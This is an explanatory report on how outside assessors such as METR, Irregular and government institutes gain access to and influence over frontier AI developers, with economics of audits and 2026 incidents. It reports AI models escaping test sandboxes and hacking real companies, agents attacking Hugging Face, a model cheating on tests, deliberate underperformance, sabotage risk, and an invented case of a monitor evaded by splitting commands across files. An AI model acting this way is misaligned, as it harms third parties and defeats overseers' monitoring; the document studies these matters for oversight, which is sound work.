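# How outside assurance bodies gain access to, and influence over, AI developers and armed forces

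## What is an outside assurance body, and what counts as accepting one?

An outside assurance body examines an organisation it does not belong to and tells other people whether that organisation's products, records or practices are sound. Accounting firms audit company accounts, laboratories test toys and kettles, and safety boards investigate aircraft crashes. Armed forces also deal with such bodies, such as testing offices and accident boards outside the chain of command. This work is new in artificial intelligence. A small number of non-profits, companies and government institutes test the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of these bodies have also begun to examine how the developers run themselves.

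The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. Communication matters because a test result that is never shared gives outsiders no confidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes global rules for accountants, defines assurance more narrowly. Its *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* requires an assessor to gather enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion, and the conclusion must aim to raise the confidence of someone other than the organisation examined.

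### Who counts as outside

Product testers classify checks by who performs them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, calls a check first-party if the maker or owner of a thing carries it out, second-party if someone with a user's interest in it does, and third-party if the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. For example, a toy manufacturer can test its own paint for heavy metals, a shop chain can test a sample before stocking the toy, or a laboratory that neither of them owns can do the testing. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the laboratory as its example of a third party. For an AI model, the equivalents are the developer's own safety team, a bank that tries the model before buying it, and an independent tester.

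Two details of these definitions cause trouble when applied to AI. The first is that a consultant who works on an organisation's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. If a developer directs a contractor's attacks on a model to find its weaknesses, the contractor is therefore first party too. The second is that ISO/IEC classes regulators as second party when they protect consumers and the public, because they act for users. On a strict reading, a government AI institute might also be second party. People in the field rarely use the terms that way, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts government tests among third-party assessments. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for assessors, so they are also arguing for their own line of work.) "Outside" is the safer word for both kinds of body, and a body is outside if the organisation it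 assesses does not control it. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A body can be independent without being impartial, for example because it hopes to be invited back.

Nine assessors come up repeatedly in the AI part of the story:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that split from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' written accounts of risk.
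- Apollo Research tests models for deception, above all for "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.
- Transluce is a non-profit research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum.
- Goodfire is a company that studies the computations inside a model.
- SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology.
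- Accenture is a consulting firm. Its September 2026 agreement with Anthropic is, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the field's first embedded third-party evaluation partnership.
- Irregular is a security company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, that tests advanced models.
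- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection, investigation

An evaluation is a measurement and doesn't need a pass mark. Testers usually give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does, as NPR explains. For example, a tester might set a model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes.

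An audit requires a standard, or at least a stated requirement, that the auditor knows before starting. The British Standards Institution, for instance, sells a service that checks algorithms and datasets, and its staff follow a published international standard when they measure bias, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The government wrote in its 2024 guidance that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This condition is hard to meet in frontier AI, which has few agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. That is slightly at odds with their counting METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

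METR calls such work a review, and "verification", which means checking a particular claim, may be the best name for much of it. For example, Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that this claim rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

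Inspection means examining the thing itself and deciding whether it meets a requirement, sometimes by professional judgement alone. An inspector might visit a data centre and try the doors of the room where a developer stores its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Inspection and audit overlap, since auditors look at products too.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes. On 26 August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had reasoned and collaborated when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator can begin without a standard but needs the record of what happened, which the organisation under investigation usually holds.

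### The assessor, the organisation and the people who rely on the report

Financial audit provides the model for how these people relate to each other. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes three parties: a practitioner who does the checking, a responsible party who answers for the thing checked, and users who rely on the result. In AI, the practitioner is the assessor and the responsible party is the developer. The users may be business customers, insurers, governments or the public. ICAEW's *The five elements* requires at least one user other than the responsible party, so a report that only the examined organisation will use falls outside the framework.

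Of the three parties, the users are the hardest to identify. When an organisation plans to put a report on its website, nobody can say in advance who will read it. ICAEW advises practitioners to accept the job only if they can identify a typical reader, such as "investors". Otherwise, it may be impossible to tell whether the criteria suit the reader. That rule is hard to apply when the readers are everyone a frontier model might affect. An insurer wants to know how likely a claim is, while a biosecurity official wants to know whether the model helps someone make a pathogen, so one report may serve neither of them well.

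Either side may do the hiring. In frontier AI, the developer generally chooses the assessor and grants access, an arrangement accountants have learned to be wary of. The IAASB tells practitioners to ask who selected the criteria, whether the work is significantly limited, and whether the client wants to attach the practitioner's name to something improperly. If practitioners cannot get the evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. AI assessors have no comparable professional rule. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions, but SecureBio's disclosure under it shows that practice can fall far short. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five for the Astra model and received four.

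The assessor's purpose is even less settled. A body may exist to help the organisation find its own faults or to protect people outside it, and many try to do both. The UK government's roadmap assigns both jobs to the same firms, which verify AI systems independently and also provide bespoke services to companies that lack the skills in house. Accountants treat combining the two as a hazard. Consulting is not assurance under the IAASB's rules, and ICAEW warns that practitioners who help to design a client's controls may later have to judge their own work.

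There is still a decent case for mixing the two. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a company's systems and then work with its staff to fix the vulnerabilities they find. METR has worked in a similar way. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise showed Anthropic where its monitor was weak and also made the existence of those weaknesses public. That same month, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The testing was probably within ICAEW's limit, because finding vulnerabilities is different from designing the fixes, but an accountant would want to know how much advice METR gave with its findings.

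The two purposes conflict when an assurance body has bad news, because a helper keeps a client's confidence and a protector may have to embarrass the client. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's two new laws about AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

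### Four steps of acceptance

An organisation can welcome an assessor warmly and ignore everything the assessor finds. "Acceptance" therefore needs breaking up:

1. The organisation lets the body in, giving it access to models, documents, systems or people.
2. The organisation answers the findings. For each one it says whether it agrees and what it will do.
3. The findings change a decision, such as a release date or a safeguard, that would otherwise have gone another way.
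4. The organisation is bound. A contract, a rule or a law obliges it to act on the findings whether it likes them or not.

An invented case shows how far apart these can be. Halden, a developer, is about to release a model that can do software work unattended for days. It invites Marrick, a small non-profit, to examine the system that monitors the model for dangerous actions. For six weeks, two of Marrick's staff have company laptops and access to the internal chat, the monitoring logs and a version of the model without its safeguards. Engineers answer their questions over lunch. Halden has done nearly all it could on the first step.

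Marrick's team finds that the monitor misses a harmful command if the model splits it across two files. This happens in 41 of 50 tries. Their report recommends that Halden fix the monitor before release or forbid unattended use until it has. Ten days later Halden's head of safety completes the second step by giving a proper answer in writing. She agrees that the test was sound, disputes how likely the behaviour is in practice, and assigns an engineer to the problem.

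Halden's executives set the launch date before Marrick arrived. At the launch meeting, Marrick's report is an annex that two of the nine people present have read. Halden releases the model on the planned Tuesday, with unattended use switched on and the old monitor in place. Marrick had some of the deepest access an outsider could ask for, but it had no influence, because the release would have been the same without it. Halden broke no promise, because the fourth step was missing from the start and it had never agreed to wait for a fix.

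Now suppose that a bank's contract with Halden forbids delivery while a serious finding remains open. The same report, or a much less detailed one, would then delay the bank's copy of the model. Conversely, a tester with little access can have real influence. For example, a tester with four days and no more access than an ordinary customer finds a prompt that unlocks weapons instructions, and Halden's engineers block it before launch.

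Outsiders can often confirm the first two steps from documents. The third is harder to confirm because it depends on what the organisation would have done otherwise. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK and US government institutes identified safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. This is fairly good evidence of influence, but a reader cannot tell whether the developers' own teams would have caught the same faults soon afterwards. The steps need not come in order. A company whose regulator can block a sale is at the fourth step, even if the regulator's officials see only the papers the company files.

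### What a body stands on

Whether the fourth step is available at all depends on the body's standing, and there are four usual bases for it.

Invitation is the weakest form of acceptance, because the organisation grants access voluntarily and can withdraw it. METR takes no payment for its evaluation work, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. If one of them stopped, METR could do little except complain publicly.

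A contract can set terms that each side can enforce, such as the length of a test, the documents on offer and the right to publish. But it protects only those who sign it, and in frontier AI the public doesn't sign these contracts and rarely sees their terms. Brundage and colleagues describe most of these agreements as bespoke and confidential.

Under a market requirement, an organisation is free to refuse assurance, but others may then refuse to deal with it. If buyers avoid goods that lack a trusted mark, manufacturers have a reason to submit their products to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, even when no general law requires it. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers by offering better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

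An organisation cannot choose whether to accept an outside assessor if the law requires one. The IAASB notes that a law may require the appointment of an assessor and give the assessor the power to see records. It may also require the assessor to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the organisation tries to narrow the work. In the United States, drug companies have needed approval before sale since the aftermath of a 1937 disaster in which a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

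Much of the outside evaluation of AI developers depends on their consent, even where laws or government bodies are involved. California's two laws of September 2026 set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a registry of evaluators. A group of experts is to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Also in September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The British and American institutes are government bodies, but their tests of unreleased models have depended on developers agreeing to take part.

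## Why do AI developers let outside assessors in or keep them out?

A developer that is free to refuse an assessor will normally let one in only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Much of the gain is credibility. Customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers want to know whether a company's advertised safeguards exist, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and they have good reason to doubt the company's own assessment. A hospital choosing an AI system, for example, can't inspect the developer's security logs, but it can read a report by an assessor who has inspected them.

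Credibility with customers can't be the whole reason AI developers let outside assessors in. Credibility helps a company most when buyers don't yet trust it. Dranove and Jin (2010) repeat the conventional wisdom that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s, in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on how buyers learn about quality. By that logic, an obscure AI developer with good safeguards should want an audit more than a famous one does, yet the best-known outside assessments have been of the largest developers.

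Outsiders also find problems early. For the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran experiments to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked outside assessors to criticise its methods. It changed the experiments in response to some of the recommendations they sent over several weeks, and published its reasons for declining others. Outside partners also offer Anthropic a wider range of test scenarios than it could build alone, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

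A developer may also let assessors in because it hopes to prevent stricter rules. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that AI companies pitch outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. President Trump has been receptive. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and presented the voluntary White House accord himself. The motive is hard to prove, because a company could make the same pledge whether it sincerely wanted scrutiny or wanted to keep regulators away.

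### What the developer risks

Developers raise the risk of losing trade secrets more often than any other. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, details of how a company trained a model might explain why the model hides its reasoning, but might also help a competitor copy the model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This would probably prevent careless leaks, but it would do less to ease a competitor's worry that an assessor who has seen two companies' methods can't forget either of them.

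Developers also worry about what their own staff will tell an assessor. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, assessors who depend on frank conversation will learn less from them.

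Assessors' findings can become evidence in court. If an assessor reports that a safeguard doesn't work and someone is later harmed, the report may help to show that the company knew. Under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, an assessor ordered by a court to disclose confidential information must try to limit the disclosure, seek a protective order and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Anthropic keeps legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, away from its embedded assessors.

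An unfavourable finding can damage a developer's reputation even without a lawsuit. Dranove and Jin cite the Chevrolet Corvair, an established car whose reputation suffered after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* described its problems. Even a favourable assessment takes staff time to set up accounts, explain internal systems and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, when the engineers who know the answers are busiest.

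### The case for volunteering

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, explain why a good seller might offer proof of quality even if nobody required it. Buyers who see no proof assume that a product is average, so the best seller gains by proving that its product is better. Buyers then lower their opinion of the sellers who stayed silent, which gives the next best a reason to come forward. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from offering proof, and buyers can work out its quality from its silence.

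Suppose three AI developers offer safety worth $9 million, $6 million and $3 million a year to a customer. Customers can't tell the developers apart, so they value each one's safety at the average, $6 million. Suppose also that audits are free and always accurate.

| Developer deciding | Value to customers if it stays silent | Value if it passes through an audit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 9 | 6 (average of 9, 6 and 3) | 9 | 3 |
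| Quality 6 | 4.5 (average of 6 and 3) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Quality 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Customers end up knowing the quality of all three, although the weakest never needed to open its doors.

Now suppose an audit costs 2, counting staff time, delay and the risk of leaks as well as any fee. The best developer still benefits, because being audited gains it 3. The second would gain only 1.5, so it stays silent. Customers value both silent developers at 4.5, which is 1.5 more than the weakest deserves. Their valuation of the second has fallen from 6, though it is no less safe. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that this fall in the value buyers place on uncertified goods can push some high-quality producers out of a market. Costly certification can then leave society worse off, even though it gives buyers better information.

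The outcome also depends on what customers expect. If they assumed that any decent developer had an audit, they would value a developer that disclosed none at only 3. The second developer would then gain 3 by disclosing an audit, so paying 2 for one would be worthwhile. Auditing could therefore sustain itself once it became customary, at the same cost that had kept it from starting.

Levin, Peck and Ye distinguish the cost of learning about quality from the cost of proving it. They give the example of drug manufacturers, which sometimes learn that an approved drug also works for a different illness but skip the expensive trials needed to certify the new use. Likewise, an AI developer that has tested its own model may know quite well how its safeguards perform and still find it expensive to convince an outsider through an audit.

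Noisy audits weaken the argument further. Suppose customers trust an audit so little that they move only halfway from their first guess to the score it reports. Their estimate of the best developer then rises from 6 to 7.5, and nobody volunteers because a gain of 1.5 doesn't cover the cost of 2. A noisy audit can also give a good developer an undeserved bad score, or a poor developer an undeserved good one. Creane and colleagues note that certification that is imperfect enough can reduce overall welfare even when it is free.

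The argument fails completely if buyers don't care about safety. An advertising agency might choose a model because it writes well and costs little. If the same model could help someone make a pathogen, the agency would bear almost none of the harm, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one. The developer of quality 9 then gains nothing from proving its quality. This is probably the biggest difference between frontier AI and cars, since the buyer of an unsafe car is likely to ride in it and so bears some of the risk.

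An outsider seldom knows whether a silent developer failed a test, refused one or never found an available assessor. A developer that does disclose results can choose which ones. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman showing a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. The customer should wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show. If a developer publishes an outside test of its model's hacking skills but nothing about biology, readers have the same reason to wonder what it left out.

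Dranove and Jin, who concentrate on healthcare, education and finance, conclude that unravelling often does not happen in practice. The theory is still useful for AI because it separates two ways of bringing more developers in: raising the reward for an audit and cutting its cost. Assessors have more control over the cost.

### How an assessor makes itself cheaper to admit

If the audit in the example cost 1 instead of 2, the second developer would let the assessor in. Technical skill lowers this cost because a capable assessor needs less help from the company's engineers and raises fewer false alarms. An assessor without that skill may be given a more limited task. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss experiments but not to repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

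Good security makes it less likely that someone will steal a model or a secret through an assessor. METR (2026) described its precautions in February 2026. It restricts most services to approved devices, has security tests or audits at least once a year, and lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation see what the model writes. These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification, a standard form of outside assurance about an organisation's security controls.

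An assessor's discretion depends partly on how its staff talk. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. New recruits practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff in its policy that betting on public prediction markets could reveal inside information, as could confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. Staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a particular capability.

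All this makes METR safe for developers to let in. It also means that some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can't speak freely about them, so the public learns less.

A developer with a launch date will find a fast tester much easier to accommodate than one who wants a month. The security company Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to return its results, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulated attacks on several models. But a fast test leaves less time to check that the test itself is safe, and events in 2026 made that a serious concern.

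### Two near misses at METR

METR (2026) describes two attacks on its defences in the spring of 2026. In March an attacker found an application that a METR researcher had put online with a faulty login, and stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a developer's models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data and the key worked only for public models, but the attacker used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests consume so much and partly because it uses the models free of charge, so had no natural limit on spending.

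The attackers who targeted METR in May seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials. After a tip-off, METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. Around the same time, a bug in its public website could have exposed unpublished results, including some that came from sensitive models and that METR had accidentally put in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

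METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. That is its own conclusion, although it investigated with Calif, a security firm it pays for advice. METR told the relevant developer about the stolen key, tightened its rules on putting applications online and hired a head of security. It also showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made small wording changes after they commented.

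METR does not seem to have lost its access over the incidents. Reuters reports that by mid-October, six of its staff had Anthropic hardware and office space. METR had avoided the worst outcome, the theft of an unreleased model, and had promptly told its partner about the key. We don't know whether developers would be as forgiving after a real leak.

### The failed tests at Irregular

Irregular's failure was more serious because it affected companies that had no part in the tests. Developers had asked Irregular to measure how well their models could attack computer systems with the usual safeguards switched off. The exercises were supposed to stay inside a simulation, but some had a live internet connection, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI attribute the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

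The earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April, but nobody noticed it until July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face in a separate test, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, saw signs of trouble and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It found problems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. On 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations affected and Irregular, the assessor, which thus learned of a fault in its own tests from the company whose models it was testing.

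Irregular told the developers involved about the breaches in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Anthropic was the first to disclose them publicly, on 30 July, and Google was the last, in September. Google had not thought the breaches worth disclosing because they had not harmed the hacked companies, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports. Irregular timed its own account to follow its customers' statements.

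The drawback of discretion is that it can hide connections between incidents from the public. For seven weeks Irregular knew that the incidents had a common cause, while readers of the news saw what looked like separate failures at separate companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and faults in how the models had behaved. Constantin's argument that the common cause turns a story about dangerous models into one about managing a supplier is therefore too simple, though Anthropic had leaned towards the same view a month earlier.

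Trust in outside testing suffered. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Like Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute had a problem during testing. It reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online in a test for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

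Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on hold while it prepared new conditions, and had resumed them by 31 August. It now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices it uses in its internal tests. By default, a test must have no internet connection, and the tester must verify this before each one. Before the real evaluation, the tester should also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision. Instructions to the model must state which targets and actions are out of bounds, and a monitor must watch each run and stop it if the model breaks these limits.

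These rules are sensible. Anthropic promised more rigorous assurance work on its vendors, so the developer now inspects the assessor, reversing their usual roles. The checks also add to the assessor's costs. A large firm can absorb these costs, but a small non-profit with two days for a test may struggle, so fewer testers will probably have access to unprotected models.

The developers did not publicly cut ties with Irregular. Anthropic wrote that it looked forward to further joint work, and Google worked with Irregular to change its testing process. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, and a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company would not restore it until it had a new way to contain the models. Testing without internet access is safer but may be less informative, because real attackers use the internet and Irregular considers controlled access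 essential to some realistic tests. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result because the test was too artificial.

### Do developers open up only after a scare?

Scandals have long led to disclosure laws. Dranove and Jin trace the American food and drug law of 1906 partly to Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, and the drug amendments of 1962 to the babies harmed by thalidomide. The dates when AI developers admitted outsiders only partly support the idea that they, too, do so mainly after an incident or under political threat.

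OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, well before any incident like those of 2026. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* recounts that in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to new models before and after release. No major accident preceded these agreements either, but there was political pressure, as California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that same month, which the governor later vetoed. The timing suggests that this pressure played a part, but the two companies may have wanted a relationship with the federal institute anyway.

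The best evidence that AI developers can accept considerable outside scrutiny without a public disaster comes from the first half of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study for which four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used them. At the time, the public did not know about the attack on Hugging Face or the Irregular breaches.

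Commitments came much faster after July. That month, OpenAI announced that it had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, 2026). On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

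Developers therefore started outside testing without a crisis, but they offered to let assessors work inside their companies only after one. It is harder to say which pressure mattered most, because within about ten weeks Anthropic and OpenAI faced the fallout from the incidents, public warnings from departing researchers, new Californian laws and a request from the White House. That request was hardly a threat. CNBC reports that Trump meant to leave the companies largely alone, and attributes the evaluators' new importance to the lack of a federal push for regulation.

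OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are a good test of how much access a developer will grant under pressure but without compulsion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he considers the chosen assessors credible. But he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the weaker White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

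An incident can also lead a developer to shut assessors out. The attack on Hugging Face raised doubts about OpenAI's control of its models, and OpenAI brought in investigators. But the Irregular breaches raised doubts about the testers as well, and Anthropic suspended their work until they accepted stricter conditions.

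## How much could outside assessors see before September 2026?

Before September 2026, an outside assessor of a frontier model could usually query the model, was given some facts about it and had a few days to work. Developers began to offer more in the second half of 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI had let three outsiders work in its offices and read the private reasoning of AI agents that had attacked another company. Even then, the developer selected and handed over most of what the assessors saw.

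### What each kind of access is for

Access can cover the model itself, the records of how a company made and uses it, and the people who know about both.

| What the assessor gets | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The model through its public interface | What will an ordinary customer meet? |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
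| The model's written reasoning | Did it fail a task because it couldn't do it or because it didn't try? |
| Signals from inside the model | How likely is a rare answer? |
| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | What could the model do after a little extra training? |
| The weights | Does the assessor get the same results when it runs the model itself? |
| Training records | Did training teach the model to hide something? |
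| Internal documents | Does the company's evidence support its claims? |
| Staff | Do the people who did the work agree with the documents? |
| Time | Do the results hold up in a second, better test? |

The public interface is a poor way to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on the number of queries may leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics. A developer can solve the first problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests. If the tester gives both versions the same tasks, the difference in their scores shows how much the safeguards achieve.

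Written reasoning helps an assessor interpret a low score. Many recent models work through a problem in words before they answer, and that reasoning might show that a model was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating on the tests. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that a model's written reasoning matches what it does, so an assessor also needs to know how the developer trained the reasoning.

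Signals from inside the model matter most for rare events. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers has a 37% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 tries. But a model generates each piece of text by choosing among options with different probabilities. A tester who can read those probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer without having to see the model give it.

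Deeper access to a model also reveals more of the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and design. They suggest "structured access", in which assessors use some of the deeper tools through a controlled connection and never hold the weights. Some of the more ambitious methods for protecting secrets are still too inefficient for developers to use at scale.

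Time affects the value of everything else in the table. An assessor who discovers on the third day that a broken tool caused a model's low score needs at least a fourth day to fix the tool and rerun the test.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to supply a definition.

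| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black box") | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | A limited view of the internals ("grey box") | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full use of the internals, including fine-tuning ("white box") | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

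An assessor with AL1 access can prove that a weakness exists with one successful attack, but it can't say much about weaknesses it failed to find. AL2 lets it target its tests better, for example at a safeguard that the developer's own results suggest is weak. Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate picture of a model's dangerous capabilities. They match the levels to three phrases in the Code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but this is their own reading, and they think the standards may change.

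The scale covers tests of what a model can do. It would be less useful for judging whether a company follows its own safety rules, which is a large part of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. Their four AI Assurance Levels, also from January 2026, describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is the best of existing practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can speak mainly about one system.
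- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 demands still more checking and fewer assumptions, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

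An assessor can have excellent access to a model and still reach only a low level of assurance. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, gives Marrick's testers the weights of its new model and a month to study them. Marrick can then describe that model very well. But it has to take Halden's word that customers will get the same model and that Halden's staff don't use a more dangerous one internally. To check those claims, Marrick would need records and interviews that have little to do with the weights.

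Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer can alter a model or the software around it in a day, so a sound conclusion may be out of date within weeks.

### From GPT-4 to tests measured in days

At first, outside assessors mostly had limited access. The oldest evaluation on METR's list dates from March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model. METR has said this work was not an audit. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it disclosed that the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and hadn't seen the final version.

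The next model on METR's list is GPT-4o, 17 months later. That gap fits the finding in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked developers' safety practices.

Researchers without an invitation could test models through ordinary accounts, but a developer might close their accounts or take legal action if they broke its terms of use. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testers from both. Almost two years later, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending such "safe harbors" for testers who followed established good practice.

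Governments relied on promises too. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. Voluntary arrangements like this and the 2024 agreements with the American institute didn't always give assessors much time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

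OpenAI had drawn criticism for the same thing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months.

Assessors could test some models without the developer's permission. METR's list for 2025 includes three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. These were done without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone could download the weights. Having the weights gives an assessor more control over a model than most of METR's partners allowed, but reveals little about how the company trained it or what its staff had noticed.

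### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic gave METR a very different kind of access in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. METR had to decide whether that argument was sound. Customers were already using both models by then.

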